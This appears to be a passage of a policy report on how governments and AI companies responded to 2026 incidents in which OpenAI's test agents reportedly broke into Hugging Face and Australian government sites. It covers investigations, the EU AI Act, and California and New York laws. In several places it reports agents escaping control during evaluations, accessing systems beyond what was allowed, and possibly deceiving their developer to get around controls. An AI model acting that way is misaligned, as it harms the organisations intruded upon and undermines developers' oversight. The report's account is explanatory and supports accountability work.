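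The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. The company could redact their text, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. OpenAI also limited the period they examined. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, while Wijk and colleagues give 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes May, when the behaviour first emerged according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report on the findings, or the days after the attack, when OpenAI had to decide whom to tell.

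This was still unusual access for outsiders, and they published within seven weeks of the attack. METR now wants independent experts to lead or review such investigations, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter suggested making investigations compulsory above a set level of severity, modelled on those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. The board can subpoena records and does not need an airline's invitation, although its full investigations often take a year or more.

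### Inquiries in Washington

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, has the strongest investigative powers of the bodies that acted. An official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The Hugging Face attack probably did not prompt the investigation, because Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack.

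The FTC can demand documents from a company and compare them with what the company told the public. If a developer had promised a safeguard and not used it, the agency could argue that the developer had deceived customers. This could give voluntary commitments legal force, but only those specific enough to be false. FTC investigations are mostly confidential and often last years, so they are of little use to a company that needs to know within days whether an agent is in its network.

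Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, about seven weeks after the company disclosed its role (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A senator acting alone can only request information, while a Senate committee can subpoena records and question executives in public. Neither can stop a training run or compensate Hugging Face.

### Australia's inquiry and its planned law

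Australia's parliament got answers sooner. Its joint committee on AI questioned OpenAI less than two weeks after the public learned of the Medicare intrusion. Altman declined to appear, but Kwon flew in from the United States and opened with an apology (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, The Straits Times, 2026).

The committee learned that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and that the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving unintended actions by its agents. Kwon said that OpenAI was reviewing tests of its agents going back to November 2025. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, testified that his company knew of no incidents involving Australian government sites. In November, after a request by Senator Fatima Payman, the government tabled almost 100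 pages of emails and text messages, which showed delays by both the government and OpenAI.

The Albanese government announced its response on 10 November. It plans a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on developers that neglect security, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Developers would also have to manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks and keep up with changing standards. The plan goes much further than the previous day's Paris Call, whose signatories only recognised the value of incident alerts.

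None of Australia's proposed changes is law yet. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, but the third is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no duty and sets no start date. The government expects to bring a bill to parliament in early 2027. The length of the reporting period is undecided, but companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. That protection is sensible because fear of being fined for every intrusion would give companies a reason not to look for intrusions.

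The review also suggested a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit it if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company intended the harm. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose staff or agents bribe foreign officials. For AI, courts would have to decide what steps were reasonable. A warning like the one OpenAI received on 5 July would probably count against a developer that restarted its tests two days later.

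Enforcement would be harder. Arab 48 describes the planned rules as applying to companies that want to operate advanced AI in Australia. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was running inside OpenAI and was not a product on sale in Australia, so a fine would matter mainly because the company also has customers there. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, raised a more immediate problem by asking where the government would find people able to test models and investigate incidents.

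### Did voluntary disclosure work?

Defenders of the companies' approach can point to OpenAI's conduct in July. The company told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, went public the next day and shut down most of the models within three days. Its technical report included embarrassing facts that few outsiders could have found, such as the decision not to stop the evaluation on 27 June. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare intrusion might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's own review. That review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, enough to use up the annual budget of the American government's AI testing centre in about 20 days.

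The Medicare case is also the critics' best evidence. When OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, its security team had known about the Australian intrusion for at least two weeks. OpenAI took another two weeks to write to Services Australia. Hugging Face had already announced the attack on itself, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet for long, whereas Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion. The public still knows little about most of the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI has notified. Some of them may have asked for privacy, and some incidents may be trivial, but only OpenAI can compare all the incidents.

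The public learned more than companies and the press chose to reveal. Hugging Face, itself a company but the victim here, disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI admitted its part. Australia's parliament brought out the figure of 100 organisations and the internal emails. But Hugging Face could disclose the attack only because it had detected the intrusion itself, and the parliament could ask questions only because OpenAI had eventually sent an email.

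No regulator could have shut down OpenAI's models as quickly as OpenAI did, which is a good reason to leave the first response to the companies. Their speed does not weaken the case for a duty to report, because sending a warning within a few days would not have slowed the July shutdown and would have brought the Australian notice forward by about a month. OpenAI and Anthropic have both told Australia's parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting, though opposing it so soon after the intrusions would have been awkward. The details of the 2027 bill will test that support more, especially if it covers accidents that never leave the laboratory.

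## The European Union's AI Act and the companies' response

Australia's government wants a regulator with powers that the European Commission, the EU's executive, already has. The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024 and covers any company that offers an AI model in the 27 member states, wherever it is headquartered. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on AI models through its AI Office. The leading frontier developers are all based outside the EU, so the Act is the best available test of whether an outside authority with compulsory powers can change what they do.

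### Which models carry the strictest duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the EU, have further duties. They must test the models, partly by attacking them to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Arab 48 notes that publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from these duties.

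Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, slightly below the threshold. Training a model with 120 billion parameters on the same data takes about 1.08 × 10^25, which is above it.

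The Commission can place a model below this threshold in the stricter tier, for example because of its capabilities or its number of users. The developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The threshold in California's frontier AI law is ten times higher, so some models fall only under the European rules.

These duties have applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models already on sale when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply, but the extra time matters little to frontier developers, who replace their models every few months.

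### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office usually starts with a request for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do it. The Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

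The Commission can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under *Article 93*, it can ask for measures against a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The law calls these "requests", but a company that ignores one can be fined.

The Commission can also fine a company for breaching its duties, giving misleading information or denying access to a model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". The Commission can therefore punish a company for hiding evidence without first proving that its model is dangerous.

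The AI Act lets officials demand information, get access to a model, stop its sale and penalise its developer. No treaty or declaration gives officials comparable powers. But the Act sets no level of capability at which training must stop. It also gives injured people no new claim for compensation, and the EU has shelved separate rules that would have made it easier to hold AI providers liable.

### The fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue

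The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or about 11 days of sales. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

Whether $600 million is enough to deter a company depends on what it would gain by ignoring the rules. Suppose a new model would add $5 billion a year to its revenue, or about $96 million a week, with a fifth of it from the EU. The company can delay the launch to finish its risk assessment, or launch on time and risk a fine. The last column shows how likely the maximum fine would have to be for delaying to cost less than launching on time.

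| Delay | Lost sales | Break-even chance of the maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks, EU only | $58 million | 10% |
| Three weeks, worldwide | $288 million | 48% |
| Six weeks, worldwide | $577 million | 96% |

The fine is therefore a reasonable deterrent when a company can comply by delaying only its European launch, but a weak one when it would have to delay everywhere. Waiting costs the company less than the lost sales, because some customers will buy later and the company saves the expense of serving them in the meantime. It can cost more if customers switch to a rival for good.

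The fine is also a smaller share of current sales when a company is growing fast. If revenue has doubled since the previous year, $600 million is 1.5% of current sales. A developer that belongs to a large group faces a higher maximum fine, because the calculation uses the whole group's turnover, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act*. For a group with $400 billion in sales, the maximum is $12 billion.

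Losing access to the European market would cost the company in this example about $4 billion a year, far more than the fine. The Commission has not yet used either penalty under the AI Act, but it has imposed large fines under other laws. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under its competition rules for digital markets, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### Who wrote the code of practice

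The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks without specifying which tests to run or how to judge the results. A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of this detail. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote it over several drafts, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Model developers also met with the drafters in separate workshops.

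The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the Act. According to Mint's *EU unveils recommendations to rein in powerful AI models*, the Commission promised that signatories would have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. Companies that refuse to sign have the same duties under the Act.

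The safety chapter requires each signatory to write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on every model with systemic risk. Signatories must test for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. ASIS, an association of security professionals, lists the chapter's security measures, such as multi-factor authentication and limits on sharing accounts. Companies kept most such details private under the White House commitments, but the Act lets officials ask to see them.

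The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Serious cybersecurity breaches have a five-day deadline. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The deadlines show that regulators think a company can make a first report much sooner than OpenAI reported the Medicare intrusion, although the code would not have required OpenAI to tell an Australian agency about it.

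### What companies asked for and what they got

Companies tried to influence the Act well before it became law. In 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. Time magazine reported on the paper in June 2023. The final Act does not classify general-purpose models as high-risk by default, which is close to what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI's argument was sensible, because the same model can write a poem or screen job applicants. But developers also determine some dangers during training, before anyone chooses a use.

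In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for foundation models. European developers, including Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had pressed for lighter rules. The final Act still kept binding duties.

The evidence about the code is harder to interpret. In April 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused large technology companies of heavily influencing the drafting and weakening the text. EU officials denied that industry pressure had weakened it. The third draft had also made it optional for companies to assess risks to fundamental rights. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, critics objected that the Act itself determines which risks companies must assess, and that these include risks to fundamental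 rights. The final code requires companies to consider such risks but does not include them among the four that every signatory must test for.

The companies' access to the drafters and the changes between drafts are documented, but it is an inference that the companies caused any particular change. Some safety researchers also wanted the code to focus on catastrophic risks, so a change in that direction could have come from people with no commercial interest in it.

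In July 2025 the leaders of nearly 50 large European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mercedes-Benz, asked for a two-year pause, according to Mint. They argued that complex rules endangered Europe's ambitions in AI. The Commission resisted a delay but proposed one four months later in a package of amendments called the Omnibus.

The Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026 to December 2027. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. From 2 December 2026, the package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

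The timing suggests that the companies' campaign worked, at least in part. But the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready, which gave the Commission another reason for the delay. The letter came from European industry, which mostly uses AI rather than building frontier models, and the Omnibus did not delay the duties for frontier models.

### Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

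OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* that Meta was the notable exception among leading Western laboratories. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. If it did go far beyond the Act, refusing to sign was a reasonable way to avoid duties that legislators had not approved. Meta must still comply with the Act, and the AI Office can now ask how it does so.

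xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach. This choice fits a company that takes catastrophic risk seriously, and equally one that wants credit for safety without disclosing more about its training data.

Bertuzzi reports that OpenAI said it had worked closely with the Commission on the Act and its codes. Industry complains more broadly that the law forces companies to spend money on lawyers instead of engineers. This argument is stronger coming from a small developer than from one that spends billions on computing.

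### Products that arrived late or not at all

Bertuzzi expects some advanced models to reach the EU a few weeks later than other markets while companies finish their compliance work. Several earlier delays had little to do with the AI Act. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, two months after a wide release elsewhere, because the Irish privacy regulator had raised questions. A year later Meta withheld its image-processing Llama models from European users, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply, and Meta's main dispute with regulators was over its use of personal data for training.

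American policy caused a more serious interruption in June 2026, when Anthropic cut access to two powerful models to comply with a US national security order, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). Virkkunen responded that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". A company can lose European sales because of its home government's policy as well as the EU's, so a product's absence from Europe is poor evidence of the Act's cost unless the reason is clear.

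### Information requests and the first possible investigations

The Commission sent its first requests in late August 2026, within four weeks of gaining its powers. According to Mondaq, the requests went to two groups. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models in use. More than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data received questions about transparency and copyright. Some news reports describe all the requests as safety requests, which overstates the scope of the Commission's safety work.

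OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission on their agents' intrusions by the end of July, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both also handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The power to compel answers made a practical difference here because the companies could no longer decide how much to disclose.

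The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European organisations and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. It received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

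The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, and the intrusions happened during tests. A Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. This reading is problematic because the exclusion ends when a company places a model on the market, and a model that escapes has not been sold.

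Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents showed a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. This argument is strongest for models that a company sells, and weaker for the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never meant to release. If the EU's courts accept the companies' reading, the Act will have much the same gap as the Council of Europe's treaty, and officials may have no power over a dangerous model until it goes on sale.

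Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, warn that the rules do not cover research and testing. The Commission rejects this claim, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express.

**Staff and access.** The AI Office has about 125 employees, and only some of them work on frontier models. Earlier, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to an answer to a parliamentary question reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office can hire outside evaluators, and the Commission is building secure environments to test models itself. Before August it had to negotiate for access to models, and it sought Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June to share it.

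A right of access may not solve that problem, because US export controls contributed to the delay over Mythos. An EU official admitted to The New Indian Express that this could happen again, and that the EU may hesitate to use its full powers against American firms. A company that expects the EU to hold back will also give less weight to the $600 million fine.

### Did the companies' pledges become law?

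Supporters of soft law argue that voluntary promises prepare the way for binding rules. The code's safety chapter is a good test of this claim because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the experts began drafting it.

| Subject | Earlier company frameworks | Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Mostly weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI | Similar dangers, plus harmful manipulation |
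| Thresholds | The company writes them | The company writes them, and the AI Office can question them |
| Outside evaluation | At the company's discretion | Expected, with exceptions for models similar to a safe one or when no qualified evaluator is available |
| Reports | The company chooses what to publish | The AI Office receives a report on each model |
| Serious incidents | Generally no fixed deadline for telling a government | Initial report within 2 to 15 days |
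| Changes to the framework | The company issues a new version | The company also sends the AI Office the new version |

The code resembles the companies' own policies too closely for coincidence. Thresholds, dangerous-capability tests and safeguards that become stricter as a model improves all appeared in those policies first. The code added outside evaluation, deadlines and submission to the regulator. It also departed from what companies preferred. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under its framework in April 2025, three months before the code made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that companies must assess.

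The dates weaken the claim that the Act itself followed from the companies' practices. The European Parliament had proposed duties for such models by June 2023, before the White House commitments and Anthropic's first published policy. Negotiators reached a deal that December, five months before companies made their pledges in Seoul. So the companies' practices shaped how they comply with the law rather than the decision to have one.

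The most demanding promise, to stop, has become only partly binding. Signatories of the code commit to proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, but they define "acceptable" themselves. In February 2026, seven months after the code came out, Anthropic was able to withdraw its promise to pause and remain a signatory. The AI Office can challenge a company's judgment by evaluating the model and demanding safeguards, which no one could do under the Seoul commitments. It has not yet publicly done so, and how strict the duty becomes depends on whether it does.

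### Could smaller markets do the same?

Few other governments without a frontier developer have tried to regulate frontier AI companies as the EU has. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* looked for rules in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, banning dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting incidents. Sixteen had provisions on at least three of these. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required a model developer to evaluate its model.

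The other governments have mostly regulated companies they already supervised, such as banks and online platforms. Their bans address what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a model can do, so officials must often wait for harm before they can act. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI can act on what they find. This may change, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for developers, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 countries.

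Smaller states might benefit from European rules without copying them. When the EU tightened its privacy law, many companies rebuilt their data systems and used the new ones worldwide. Christoph argues that AI is different, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and give its full risk documents only to Europe. Iradukunda replies that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, which makes them a global baseline for signatories. Each is probably right about a different part of the code. If a company trains a model to refuse help with a pathogen, users in Chile get that protection too, but Chile's government does not receive the report that went to the AI Office.

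The policy analyst Anton Leicht doubts that such states can constrain frontier developers at all. He argues that these states should regulate how people and companies use AI, and points to the EU's repeated delays and the political risks of enforcement. The delays are weak evidence about frontier models, since the Omnibus did not postpone the duties on those models. His point about enforcement is stronger, especially for a country with a smaller market and less money for testing than the EU.

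A cheaper option for Chile would be to require any developer selling there to hand over the safety report it has already prepared for the AI Office, with the same protection for trade secrets. Providing a copy takes little work, so the developer would have little reason to leave, and Chile could learn which risks the developer had found without needing its own laboratory. Several countries making the same demand together would have more leverage than Chile alone, but they would still depend on the AI Office to check whether the reports were accurate.

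## United States law, lobbying and the White House accord

The European Commission can request documents from OpenAI, but the documents, the engineers who wrote them and the models they describe are mostly in California. The US government can question staff, seize records and freeze money without another government's help. It can also forbid exports, as it did with Anthropic in 2026. But Congress has passed no law on how frontier developers must manage dangerous capabilities, so the main binding rules on that subject come from individual states.

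### California's vetoed bill

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in February 2024. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have required a yearly outside audit and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, for example by helping with a weapon that could kill many people.

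The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2024). For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, that is $20 million and then $60 million.

The bill became weaker as it moved through the legislature. An April draft of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) would have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office to which developers had to report every safety incident. In August legislators dropped the office and the threat of perjury charges for false statements to it. They also limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. Anthropic had suggested several of these changes, and afterwards told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported the bill. OpenAI,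 Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules.

The state Senate had passed an early version by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The Senate approved the weaker final text by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models even if no one used them for anything risky, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

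### What SB 53 lost before it passed

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, began in January 2025 with whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. He added duties for developers that summer. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for the Assembly's vote that September, lists the last changes.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
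| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Companies with the full duties | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Updating who is covered | The attorney general, by regulation | The legislature, on advice from a state department |
| Risks from a company's internal use of its models | Published assessments | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Incidents to report | Some that had caused no harm | Mostly those that cause harm |
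| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees |

Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, while saying it would prefer federal rules. It wrote to legislators that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Anthropic would therefore have to change little to comply, but the bill would bind a rival tempted to drop those practices.

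Three business associations, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error and wanted 60 days to correct violations. They also objected that 15 days might be too short to establish the facts of an incident, though the law lets a company amend its report later. Their best argument was that a small company can build a dangerous model, as Newsom's expert group had warned.

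Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps SB 1047's computing threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue threshold. Newsom had objected to judging models by size, but this evidently mattered less to him when the duties were lighter.

### How a company's own promise becomes enforceable

If a developer in San Francisco releases a model without a safeguard it promised in its own framework, SB 53 provides a three-step remedy that the Council of Europe's treaty does not.

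First, under the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, outside assessment, the security of model weights and internal use of its models.

Second, breaking the framework is illegal, because the penalty section in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026) covers a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The attorney general would have to prove only that the developer published the promise and went ahead with the release without the safeguard, not that the release hurt anyone or that the safeguard was a good idea.

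Third, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, so a victim or a campaign group would have to persuade the attorney general to act. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, which means Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A public finding that it had broken its own safety policy would probably hurt the company more than the penalty.

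The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about a company's compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that skips a promised test and then claims to have run it therefore commits two violations.

The weak point of SB 53 is that the company still writes its own promise. The statute requires it to describe its thresholds but doesn't say how strict they must be, so a vague framework is safer for the company than a precise one. The company can also change the framework, and has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons. It could in principle revise a threshold, release the model and explain the change afterwards, although leaving the old version online in the meantime might mislead people. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.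 It had to publish a justification, but nobody had the right under the law to reject it.

California's rules on models that a company uses only in-house go further than most. The company's framework must cover the risks of that use, and every three months the company sends a summary of its assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps the summaries confidential.

### Would California have heard about the 2026 intrusions?

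A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

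OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal meets none of these tests. The Hugging Face attack might fit the last category, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. But OpenAI could argue that its agents broke rules without deceiving anyone, or that the risk was never catastrophic. The amendment that limited some categories to incidents causing harm made California less likely to hear about near misses, which a regulator most needs to know about before something worse happens.

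The Hugging Face attack has also led to a class action against OpenAI in a California court. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed it with the law firm Gerstein Harrow under a state law on computer access, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### New York, Illinois and the market for auditors

New York's RAISE Act lost much of its force in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Most of the remaining duties resemble California's, but New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for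 reporting safety incidents and set up an office to oversee the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the signed version and repeated that they wanted a federal law.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, two years before they would have begun under a California draft whose audit requirement was dropped. The value of an audit depends on the auditor, and California took up that subject in September 2026 with two further bills. AB 1405 centres on a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 is about independent bodies that check AI models. The first draft of SB 813, from 2025, would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits if their models had passed such a check. This would give companies a reason to accept outside checks, but also a reason to look for the most lenient body.

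### The push for a single federal rule

Preemption means a federal rule overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In May the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws on AI. In a newspaper article, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the ban too blunt. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

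President Trump then tried to achieve part of this by executive order in December 2025. He set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court or Congress overrides it.

The companies' argument for a single rule is reasonable when states disagree about how to test the same model. It is weaker for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which require much the same documents. California also lets developers satisfy its rule on incident reports by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, but this clause has no effect until such a federal rule exists. California's legislators applied the single-rule principle in favor of their own law when they preempted the state's cities and counties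 from regulating frontier models.

OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). This fits its position on SB 1047 two years earlier, that the federal government should set the rules. A national law could add federal duties or replace state duties with weaker ones, and OpenAI's call for "national" rules is compatible with both. Congress is unlikely to settle the question soon. Duball reports that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, considers a House task force's principles obsolete and agreement on new ones "elusive".

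### Money on both sides

Companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. In 2025 Meta reported about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Meta's figure is a poor measure of its interest in AI rules because it also covers lobbying on privacy, children's safety and competition law.

It is easier to tell which side election spending supports. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state laws on AI, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. Meta set aside about $65 million for its own committees to spend on state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards.

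One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. OpenAI welcomed the act while its president, Brockman, helped to pay for a campaign against Bores. Brockman is entitled to his own politics, but a legislator considering a similar bill in another state will notice both OpenAI's welcome and Brockman's funding.

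The developers take different positions on regulation. Anthropic supported SB 53 and opposed the ten-year ban. OpenAI prefers federal rules, and Meta pays for campaigns against state regulation. Musk backed SB 1047 when the other large developers did not. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that its public stance on regulation could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. Its worst conflict with the government, however, was over military use of its models. The Defense Department barred Anthropic as a supplier after it refused to lift limits on that use.

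### What the record shows about influence

Opponents of SB 53 thanked legislators for improvements made in earlier weeks, and the final law is weaker than the draft in almost every respect. Legislators therefore changed the bill while industry was pressing them to, but this does not show which changes industry caused. The associations wanted the law to depend on a model's risk rather than the developer's size, but in one of the largest changes, legislators kept the size test and raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The associations also did not get the 60 days they wanted for correcting violations.

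Some of the cuts have other explanations that are at least as plausible. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, so Wiener had good reason to write one the governor would sign, even if no company had lobbied either of them. But companies had campaigned for that veto, so they may have influenced SB 53 indirectly. Only private correspondence or candid accounts from the people involved could separate these causes.

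The vote on the ten-year ban is evidence on the other side. Large technology companies and investors favoured the ban, and the president's party controlled the Senate, but it still lost by 98 votes. Republican governors and attorneys general had fought it, along with child safety groups. Companies seem to have more success narrowing a bill that few voters follow than winning a public fight.

### The White House accord

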